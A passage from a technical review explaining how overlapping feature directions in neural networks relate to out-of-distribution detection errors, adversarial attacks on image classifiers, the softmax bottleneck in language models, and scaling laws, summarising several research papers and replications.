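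Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, combines the highest softmax probability with a distance that adds information the probability does not contain. To compute this distance, it finds the directions, typically 512, along which the representations of correctly classified training pictures vary most. It removes those directions from a new picture's representation and measures how far the remainder lies from the remainders of training pictures in the predicted class. CANARY did at least as well as the highest softmax probability alone in 382 of 385 tests on the main measure. The gains were mostly small, with the average AUROC rising from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for the EfficientNet-B4.

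Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error if the picture's representation is typical of the wrong class. Interference can cause this, as with the two pentagon pictures that share a representation. No detector that uses only this layer can tell the two pictures apart, whether it relies on energy, masking, caps or distances.

### Is superposition the cause?

DICE and ReAct show that unfamiliar pictures cause irregular activations and noisy logits, but not that the network is short of dimensions. The DenseNet had 342 dimensions for 10 or 100 classes, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 for 1,000 classes, so all the class vectors could have been perpendicular. If superposition is responsible, it must be superposition of features, which are much harder to count than classes.

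Unit contributions cannot answer the question, because they depend on how features are spread over the units. In the first example, a truck with the representation (4, 0) had a logit of 1 for the ship class, whose vector is (0.25, 0.97). The two units contributed 1 and 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees leaves the logit at 1 but changes the contributions to −1.44 and 2.44. DICE could therefore mask the two versions differently, although the false activation is the same.

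Shared features would explain many of the errors as well as interference does. Sun and Li relate their method to Dietterich and Guyer's "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that modern detectors work by checking for familiar features. If so, a lichen with coral-like branches would be classed as familiar because branching is real evidence for coral, and a wider network would make the same mistake.

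### An experiment that could decide it

A direct test would vary the amount of superposition and keep everything else fixed. Gorton and Lewis, who studied superposition in ResNet-18, had no method for controlling it in real models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) controls it in small networks by placing a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before the final layer.

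The same arrangement would work for unfamiliar inputs. One could build artificial data from known features, including some that are irrelevant to every class. Training a second output layer to predict the irrelevant features would make the network represent them instead of discarding them. The unfamiliar inputs would contain only irrelevant features, so shared evidence could not explain a false activation, and overlap between feature representations would be the most likely cause.

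If superposition is the cause, these false activations should grow as the bottleneck narrows. For unrelated features, the typical leak is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the bottleneck's width, so reducing the width from 400 to 100 should roughly double the leak and raise FPR95. If neither changed, something else would have to be the cause. The networks being compared would need similar accuracy and logit sizes on familiar inputs, because a narrow bottleneck may produce a worse classifier. They should also omit batch normalisation, to rule out the cause that Sun and colleagues proposed.

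Since the features are known, one could also subtract the overlap terms from each logit and keep the shared evidence. If overlap makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar, this correction should lower FPR95, most of all in the narrowest networks. Running DICE and ReAct at each width would show whether they remove the same interference or something else.

For a network such as ResNet-50, researchers would first have to estimate the features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They could then check whether the overlaps between these directions and the class vectors predict the stray logits on iNaturalist pictures. A match would be weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because the autoencoder may merge two related features into one direction, and shared evidence would then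 look like overlap.

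## Do adversarial attacks exploit the same overlap?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although its true class is still the same. In a photograph, the change is usually too small to see. Unfamiliar pictures produce false activations by accident, but an attacker can choose which false activations to produce. Leaks from unrelated features usually cancel in part, so the attacker can do more by combining leaks that all raise the same score.

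Most attacks use the network's gradient. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever the total change exceeds a fixed limit ε, the method moves the input back to that limit. The limit can apply to the overall length of the change or to the largest change in any single input value.

### The best attack on a linear network

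Stevinson and colleagues first studied attacks on the linear networks described earlier, which identify the class with the most evidence. The input has a block of numbers for each class. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and the true class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input x to h = W_e x, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then computes the logits z = W_d h. The rows of W_d are the class vectors w_c. Column v_i of W_e is the direction that represents input number i in h.

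This task has an advantage over photographs, because the researchers can recompute the true class after any change. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true class.

Suppose the attacker wants class k to overtake class j. A change δ to the input raises the margin z_k − z_j by

(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = g · δ, with g = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

This dot product equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. For a given length of δ, it is largest when δ points along g. The best attack is therefore

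δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

and it raises the margin by ε‖g‖. Each input number i changes in proportion to v_i · (w_k − w_j). If all the directions were perpendicular, the attacker would change only the evidence for classes j and k. With overlap, changing the evidence for other classes helps too.

The pentagon of five classes shows the effect. Suppose an input contains evidence of 0.6 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2, and 0.2 each for classes 3 and 5. The table gives the best attack of length 0.2 from class 1 to class 2.

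| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.40 | +0.07 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.12 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

The network now predicts class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. The attack mostly changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which are neither its source nor its target. Class 3 is a neighbour of class 2 and two steps from class 1, so more evidence for class 3 raises the class 2 logit and lowers the class 1 logit. Evidence for class 5 has the opposite effect, so the attack reduces it.

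If the five directions were perpendicular, the best attack of the same length would lower class 1 by 0.14 to 0.46 and raise class 2 by 0.14 to 0.54. The network's answer would change, but the true class would change too, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the attacks that gradient search finds. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about zero. Adding biases and a ReLU after the scores did not change the results for the two larger cases. For 90 classes, an attack that only estimates the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the formula, and one that uses only the network's scores had 0.55.

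Independent replicators obtained cosines of 1.00 in all three cases. They attribute the closer match to continuing the search after the network's answer had changed.

These matches are weak evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, g is the gradient of the margin whether or not any directions overlap, so a gradient attack has to follow it. The replication found that attacks matched the formula just as closely in networks with perpendicular directions, even though the attacks failed there, so showing that overlap matters requires varying it.

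### More room, fewer successful attacks

When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. They then kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attacks with a budget of 0.2.

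| Classes per dimension | Width 2, original | Width 2, replication | Width 5, original | Width 5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Accuracy under attack falls in every column as crowding increases. The original figures suggest that a wider network withstands attacks better at the same level of crowding, at least once there are two or more classes per dimension. The replication supports this only at four classes per dimension. The replicators trained their networks for four times as long. They also used random starting points and repeated searches, which the original paper describes but they found missing from its released code.

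Stevinson and colleagues do not explain the apparent conflict between the 92.0% in the top row and the 1,000 failed attacks. The two results are compatible if the other 8% are inputs that the network already misclassified or whose true class the attack changed.

Two further results link the attacks to overlaps between particular class vectors. When the researchers forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts. They also give an example with three classes in a plane, where class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 points along (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead points along (0.71, −0.71), the attack reduces the evidence for class 3 by more than it changes the evidence for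 class 1 or class 2. Both networks have three classes in two dimensions, so knowing the number of classes and dimensions is not enough to predict the attack.

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition differently, by changing the sparsity of the training data. They trained 30 of Elhage and colleagues' small reconstruction networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the least sparse data, every feature was active on every input, and in the sparsest, each feature was active on a tenth of inputs. The sparser the data, the more features a network stored per dimension, and the more an attack could increase its reconstruction error.

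Vulnerability fell temporarily when the networks arranged their features in opposed pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this, but it fits the earlier finding that ReLU removes negative interference. In an opposed pair, each feature receives interference only from its opposite, and that interference is always negative.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to compare the networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should lead them to underestimate the effect, since an input with fewer active features leaves fewer ReLUs active for the attack to pass through. The experiment shows that overlap magnifies errors in reading features, but it does not show that overlap changes decisions, because the networks do not classify anything.

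### Why an attack on one network can fool another

Attacks often transfer, meaning that a change designed to fool one network also fools a separately trained one. Overlap may explain this, because if the feature directions in two networks differ only by a rotation, each pair of features has the same dot product in both networks, and the best attack is also the same.

To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained linear networks with seven classes and a width of 2 from different random starting weights. When the evidence for different classes was independent, the networks arranged the classes differently each time, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, training fixed their order around the circle, and 98% transferred.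 The replication found the same trend, though the effects differed in size.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a bottleneck just before the final layer. They could not derive the best attack on these models from a formula, because many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the representation. Instead, they compared two lists of numbers, each with one entry per class.

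The input-space profile measures how strongly the change in the pixels pushes each class's logit:

a_c = g_c · δ

where g_c is the gradient of the logit of class c with respect to the pixels. The latent profile uses only the final layer's weights. For an attack from class j to class k, it is

r_c = w_c · (w_k − w_j)

If the attack moves the representation along w_k − w_j, the logit of every other class should change in line with its entry in r. Stevinson and colleagues left out the source and target classes when they calculated the correlation between the logit changes and r. An attack lowers the source logit and raises the target logit by design, so including them would have inflated the correlation. On CIFAR-10, this leaves eight classes.

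In one of their examples, an attack makes the network label a truck as a car. The attack also raises the "ship" logit and lowers the "horse" logit. The attacker intended neither change, but both follow the pattern of overlaps in the final layer. The higher "ship" score is a false activation like those at the start of this report, except that a deliberate change to the pixels helped produce it.

The table gives averages over five training runs for attacks that change each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range. Mean overlap is the average absolute cosine between two class vectors. Agreement is the correlation between the overlaps from different runs.

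| Dataset and width | Correlation of profiles | Mean overlap | Agreement across runs | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 30 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 66.2% |
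| CIFAR-100, 50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 70.2% |

The correlation also fell as width increased on two other image datasets, from 0.83 to 0.18 on STL-10 and from 0.52 to 0.33 on Tiny ImageNet.

Low accuracy cannot explain the trend. The network with the tightest CIFAR-10 bottleneck was right only 58.7% of the time, so it may be easy to fool for reasons unrelated to overlap. But Stevinson and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50, which reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10 even at width 2. Its profiles had a correlation of 0.80 at that width and 0.33 at width 10, where its accuracy was 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at about 83% while the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15.

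However, a narrow layer also raises the correlation for another reason. An attack can affect the logits only by moving the representation, and to succeed it has to move it at least partly towards w_k − w_j. If the direction of movement were otherwise random, its cosine with w_k − w_j would average 0.64 in 2 dimensions and 0.26 in 10. The correlation of the profiles roughly follows this cosine when the class vectors are evenly spread, so part of the decline on CIFAR-10 would occur regardless of what attacks exploit. At width 10, the class vectors can also be almost perpendicular, which leaves little variation in the latent profile to compare. CIFAR-100 gives stronger evidence, because random directions would average 0.18 at width 20 and 0.08 at width 100, far below the measured 0.61 and 0.34.

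### A wider layer did not make the classifiers safer

If overlap between class vectors were the main weakness of these classifiers, reducing it should make attacks fail more often. Stevinson and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in a separate test of whether the bottleneck makes networks fragile in general.

| Width | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy on blurred, noisy and similar pictures | Accuracy under attack |
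|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Widening the layer raises accuracy on corrupted pictures but hardly changes accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is not just due to a lack of capacity. The results also count against class overlap as the main cause of the vulnerability. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 cut the mean overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but attacks still made the wider network misclassify about 85% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 80% for the narrow one.

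The class vectors therefore help determine which other scores an attack moves, but the classifiers are vulnerable even when those vectors barely overlap. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but this experiment did not measure them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They point out that an attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, which may differ between networks.

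Training runs do not always agree. Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on more than 14 million pictures and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck. It classified almost every picture correctly, and its class vectors were about equally far apart, but their order differed from run to run. The researchers suggest that the networks trained only on CIFAR-10 agreed because the same pairs of classes were hard for all of them to tell apart.

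### Weight decay without a bottleneck

Weight decay can have a similar effect to a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 at the full width of 384 with increasing amounts of weight decay. They estimated how many dimensions each network used by counting the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in its representations.

| Weight decay | Dimensions used | Correlation of profiles |
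|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create unintended vulnerabilities. But the table shows the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeed, and the bottleneck experiment showed that the pattern can change a great deal while the success rate stays the same.

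A shortage of dimensions cannot fully explain the rise in correlation either. Ten class vectors fit into nine dimensions as a simplex, with no positive overlap, yet the correlation is already 0.68 at nine dimensions. Even six dimensions can hold up to twelve class vectors without positive overlap.

### What training against attacks changes

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, training them to resist those attacks might reduce superposition. Adversarial training builds this resistance by generating attacks during training and including the attacked inputs in the loss.

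Gorton and Lewis applied adversarial training to their reconstruction networks, weighting clean and attacked inputs equally. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap was about half as large after adversarial training. Many of the networks were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, and Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others. The three-class example above shows how the arrangement can matter.

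Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure of superposition for real networks. They used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and fitted sparse autoencoders to the outputs of the network's four main stages. Each autoencoder had to reconstruct these outputs from a fixed number of active features (8, 16 or 32). If a network packs in more features, its outputs should be harder to reconstruct this way. The reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks, so they infer that these networks contain less superposition.

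They say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training might make a network's outputs vary in fewer directions, which would make the outputs easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features an attack switches on. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under a weaker, one-step attack. The large increase would be expected if attacks work by combining many small leaks. But attacked pictures are also unusual inputs for the autoencoder, so approximating them may take extra features.

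Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They too fitted sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features from each feature's share p_i of the total activation:

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

F is 100 if 100 features have equal shares, and close to 1 if one feature accounts for nearly all the activation. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

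On simple images of digits and clothing, adversarial training increased F by up to 100% when the network had to distinguish only two classes, and reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. The effect also depended on the network's width. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained them.

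Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness does not always require less superposition. But they expect features to disappear when the task is hard, and classifying images into a thousand ImageNet classes is hard for a ResNet-18, so their account is compatible with Gorton and Lewis's finding. Also, F counts features but does not measure the angles between them. A wide network might become more robust by adding features in directions that interfere little with the others.

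### Which features disappear

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that when adversarial training reduces superposition, it does so because the network drops the features an attacker can easily disturb, leaving fewer features to share its dimensions. The experiment uses the same reconstruction network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplies 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities tested, whereas ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsities.

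The result is clear-cut partly because of how the experiment defines weak features. When each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, a typical input contains three strong features with values of about 5.7, while an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19. The attack budget is a tenth of the input's average length, or about 1. The attacker can therefore change a weak feature by about five times its value, so the network loses little by ignoring it.

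The paper also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the retained ones. The formula it gives measures overlap between the network's 20 hidden units instead of between its 100 features, so this claim needs checking.

If the explanation holds for real networks, it weakens one argument that superposition causes adversarial examples. Dropping fragile features would both make a network more robust and reduce its superposition, even if superposition had never contributed to its vulnerability.

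### Fragile features in the data

In a rival account, the fragility comes from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses these patterns like any other evidence, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the photograph.

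They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. This is broader than the definition in this report, because the network need not represent f along a direction. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average remains positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture:

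average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but fails this test.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen target class. They then labelled the picture with that class, so a picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

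| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, same target for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the visible features mislead the classifier on the test. If every dog picture is labeled "cat" during training, for example, the classifier learns that dog features predict "cat". It still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so the tiny changes must contain real evidence for the target classes.

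This finding is compatible with the idea that attacks exploit overlap. In the pentagon example, most of the change went to classes 3 and 5, but the attack also raised the real evidence for class 2 from 0.40 to 0.47. A new network trained on many such inputs labeled "class 2" could learn from that evidence. Gorton and Lewis give a similar explanation, in which attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

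The transfer of attacks between networks doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks transferred most often to the network designs that learned most from the attacked pictures. They attribute this to fragile features that different networks learn from the same data. Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to overlaps that are similar across networks, but these overlaps also come from the data.

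The accounts differ on what should happen when only the network changes. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that represents it perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one where it interferes with them. Their results from linear networks support this. Attacks on the same kind of data succeeded in narrow networks but failed in networks with a dimension for every class, and fragile features in the data cannot explain that difference. On photographs, however, accuracy under attack was about as low at width 10 as at width 2, as expected if the classifiers rely on fragile features at every width.

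Neither side claims to have the only explanation. Ilyas and colleagues say their results do not rule out other causes, and they cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran built without non-robust features. A network trained on those examples did not learn to classify ordinary pictures well, so at least some attacks succeed without adding useful evidence for the target class.

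## Does the same thing happen when a language model picks a word?

A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step, the network turns the text so far (the context) into a representation h. The final layer and softmax then use h to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The final layer is therefore a classifier whose classes are tokens.

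A language model picks a word with a very crowded classifier. ResNet-18 has about two classes per dimension, while Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has over 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 per dimension. At most 2m vectors, or 8,192 here, can fit without any two overlapping positively, so many of Llama's class vectors must overlap this way.

A photograph of a truck has one correct class, but a context usually allows several next tokens, such as "cats" or "dogs" after "I like", so the ideal output is a set of probabilities. A false activation is then a positive contribution to the logit of a token that could not sensibly come next.

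### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that a final layer of this kind cannot produce every set of probabilities. Their argument uses a table A with a row for each context, a column for each token, and the logarithm of the true probability in each cell. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others.

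The model's table of logits is the product of a matrix of context representations, which has m columns, and a matrix of class vectors, which has m rows, so its rank is at most m. Softmax then subtracts the logarithm of each row's denominator from every logit in that row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. The model's log-probabilities therefore have a rank of at most m + 1, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however good its earlier layers are.

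*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the restriction with a toy model that has a width of 1 and three tokens, A, B and C, with weights of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. The representation is a single number h, so the logits are 0.55h, 0.71h and 0.29h. B is the most likely token when h is positive, and C is the most likely when h is negative. A can never be the most likely because its weight lies between the other two.

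The same thing can happen in more dimensions. If a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same average of their logits, so it cannot exceed all of them. Finlayson and colleagues cite work by Demeter and others showing that real models could contain such tokens, and work by Grivas and others finding that they rarely do.

Tokens that can win may still be unable to share the probability correctly. Suppose the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man. The logits then obey the same equation for every h, which means that

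p_king × p_woman = p_queen × p_man

In the context "The painting shows a king and a woman. The taller figure is the", the right probabilities might be 0.5 for "king" and 0.5 for "woman". But if the model gives both words the same probability p, the probabilities of "queen" and "man" must multiply to p², so they add up to at least 2p. The model can therefore give "king" and "woman" at most 0.25 each, and "queen" and "man" then get the other half. Adding layers before the final one would not help.

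How much the bottleneck matters depends on the rank of real language, which nobody can measure directly. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it is high. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in international news but seldom in a history of the United States, and they doubt that a few hundred basic patterns could generate all such dependencies. Even if they are right, a high rank shows only that some error is unavoidable. The table's singular values measure how much each independent pattern contributes. The smallest possible total squared error in the log-probabilities is the sum of the squares of the singular values after the first m + 1, so the error is small if the remaining patterns contribute little.

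Yang and colleagues also tested a model without the limit. It computes several softmax distributions from the same context, each with its own representation, and averages the probabilities. Because the logarithm of a sum is not linear, the rank of the resulting log-probability matrix can exceed m + 1. The models were compared by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, where lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of news text, the mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer weights. The gain fits the hypothesis, although a mixture could also help for reasons other than rank. The models were also small recurrent networks with a few hundred dimensions.

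### Why a small error matters when sampling

Many programs sample the next token from the model's probabilities, because always taking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text. Tiny stray probabilities then matter more than they do for a classifier's top answer. If 100,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, they add up to 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing at least one in a 200-token passage is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The bad token then becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

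The usual remedy is truncation sampling, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero before the model picks one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 95%. Epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability, and eta sampling adjusts that threshold based on how spread out the probabilities are.

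Finlayson and colleagues give a condition under which a threshold is certain to remove every impossible token. Write p_c for the model's probability of token c and q_c for the true one. Suppose the model never underestimates any token by more than a factor of e^δ, so that p_c ≥ q_c e^(−δ). Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so whatever the model adds to token i it must take from the others:

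p_i − q_i = Σ_{c≠i} (q_c − p_c) ≤ (1 − e^(−δ)) Σ_{c≠i} q_c ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

A token with a probability above 1 − e^(−δ) therefore has a true probability above zero.

This explains why a threshold is a sensible kind of rule, but it does little to justify the thresholds people use. The best fixed thresholds in the paper's tests were between 0.0003 and 0.0009. For the guarantee to hold at 0.0009, the model would have to be implausibly accurate, never underestimating a token's probability by more than about 0.09%. In practice, truncation must work because most bad tokens happen to have very low probabilities. No threshold can remove a bad token while keeping a good one that has a lower probability.

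### A test for probabilities that may be artefacts

To deal with that case, Finlayson and colleagues use the class vectors themselves. The cross-entropy gradient for each logit is again p_c − q_c, so the gradient for the representation is Σ_c (p_c − q_c) w_c. If h is the best possible representation for this context, the gradient is zero, and so

Σ_c p_c w_c = Σ_c q_c w_c

So the average class vector is the same under the model's probabilities as under the true ones. This gives m equations for the unknown true probabilities. There are far more tokens than equations, so many distributions satisfy the equations, but some don't.

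To test token i, the sampler checks whether any distribution r gives the token zero probability, satisfies the equations, and has no r_c above p_c e^δ. If no such distribution exists, the token's true probability must be positive, and the sampler accepts the token. If one exists, the model would have produced the same output even if the token were impossible, so the probability it gave the token may be an artefact of the bottleneck. The sampler then rejects the token and draws again.

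In the toy model with h = 2.55, the average weight is 0.585. Finlayson and colleagues let e^δ be 1.9.

| Token | Weight | Model's probability | Highest value allowed | Distribution that omits the token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.63 | B 0.70, C 0.30 | Reject |
| B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.95 | None, since A and C average at most 0.55 | Accept |
| C | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 | A 0.78, B 0.22, but A exceeds its limit | Accept |

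The model gives token A nearly twice the probability of token C, yet the sampler rejects A and keeps C. A mixture of B and C has the same average as the model's output, just as classes 2 and 5 of the pentagon together resemble class 1.

A real example comes from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,600. After "Taylor", it assigns 43% to "Swift" and 0.22% to the fragment "Sw". The test rejects "Sw" but accepts "Hanson", which has only 0.17%. Finlayson and colleagues think "Sw" probably gets its probability because its vector is aligned with the one for "Swift". But the test also rejects plausible tokens, such as the surnames "Lee" and "Martin", because it rejects every token it can't prove belongs.

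The full calculation took over a minute for one token. Replacing the 700 to 1,200 or so equations with their 20 most important combinations reduced this to about a second, and skipping the calculation for tokens already above the threshold brought the average down to about 0.1 seconds. Finlayson and colleagues compared their method with ordinary eta sampling on four sizes of GPT-2. When both methods kept few tokens, theirs scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher on MAUVE, a measure out of 100 of how closely generated text resembles human text. When they kept more, neither was consistently better. Human judges preferred the new method in 43% of comparisons and the old one in 38%, and in a stricter setting the split was 48% to 47%.

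Using more of the equations raised the MAUVE score, which Finlayson and colleagues regard as direct evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors. This is better evidence than the overall comparison because the number of equations was the main thing that changed. But the proof assumes that every context has its best possible representation, and a real network can only approximate this because it computes all its representations with the same weights.

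Their work also suggests why developers have been able to ignore the bottleneck. As the researchers added contexts, the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities stopped growing at 1,600 without truncation but rose far beyond that with it. Truncation breaks the linear pattern because it sets the probabilities of a different group of tokens to zero in each context. The higher rank removes the restriction that Yang and colleagues described, but it does not make the probabilities correct.

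### Wider models have less interference and lower loss

Typical overlaps shrink as 1/√m, so squared overlaps shrink as 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* connects this to the scaling law for language models, whose loss falls smoothly as they grow.

The researchers began with a version of Elhage and colleagues' reconstruction network that had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They used weight decay to control how many features it stored. With strong decay, the network kept only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. When they reversed the decay, so that it pushed the vectors towards length 1, the network stored every feature with some overlap. The loss was then roughly proportional to 1/m for three quite different distributions of feature frequency. At the same width, networks with more superposition, and so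 more overlap, also had a lower loss.

A short calculation extends the argument to cross-entropy. Suppose h points exactly along the vector of the correct token. Every other token then has a stray logit x proportional to its overlap with that vector, and contributes exp(x) ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 to the softmax denominator, up to a common factor. According to the paper, the average of x reflects how tokens are related in the data and barely depends on width. The average of x² falls as 1/m, and so does the part of the loss that depends on width. The same effect lowered the correct class's probability in the example with 1,000 image classes.

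The researchers then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between the class vectors roughly followed 1/m. They measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ covers everything that does not depend on model size, including the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width, compared with 50% if the exponent were exactly 1. From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

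But an exponent near 1 does not identify the mechanism, because the paper mentions two other explanations that also predict a loss proportional to 1/m. In both, random errors average out as a network grows, and overlap between tokens plays no role. The researchers reply that these explanations apply to networks that are large relative to their data or task, whereas language models have far more to represent than they have dimensions. This is a reason to prefer superposition, but it does not test that explanation.

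The overlaps don't settle the matter either, because vectors chosen at random also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The measurement on real models would look much the same if training had done nothing to arrange the vectors. Depth is another complication, because wider models usually have more layers. The researchers split the loss into a part that depends on width and a part that depends on depth. They do not know the form of the depth part, but they expect it to shrink at a similar rate to the width part in models that balance width and depth well. If it does, the fitted exponent partly describes depth. A stronger test would change the amount of overlap in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed, as weight decay did in the small networks.

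### Raising one token raises others

Vectors of equal length and random direction in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.016. If h moved along one token's vector far enough to raise that token's logit by 5, an unrelated token's logit would typically rise or fall by about 0.08. Among 128,000 tokens, the largest increase would be about 0.35, which would raise that token's odds by about 40%. Such changes could be detected over thousands of sentences, though not in a single one.

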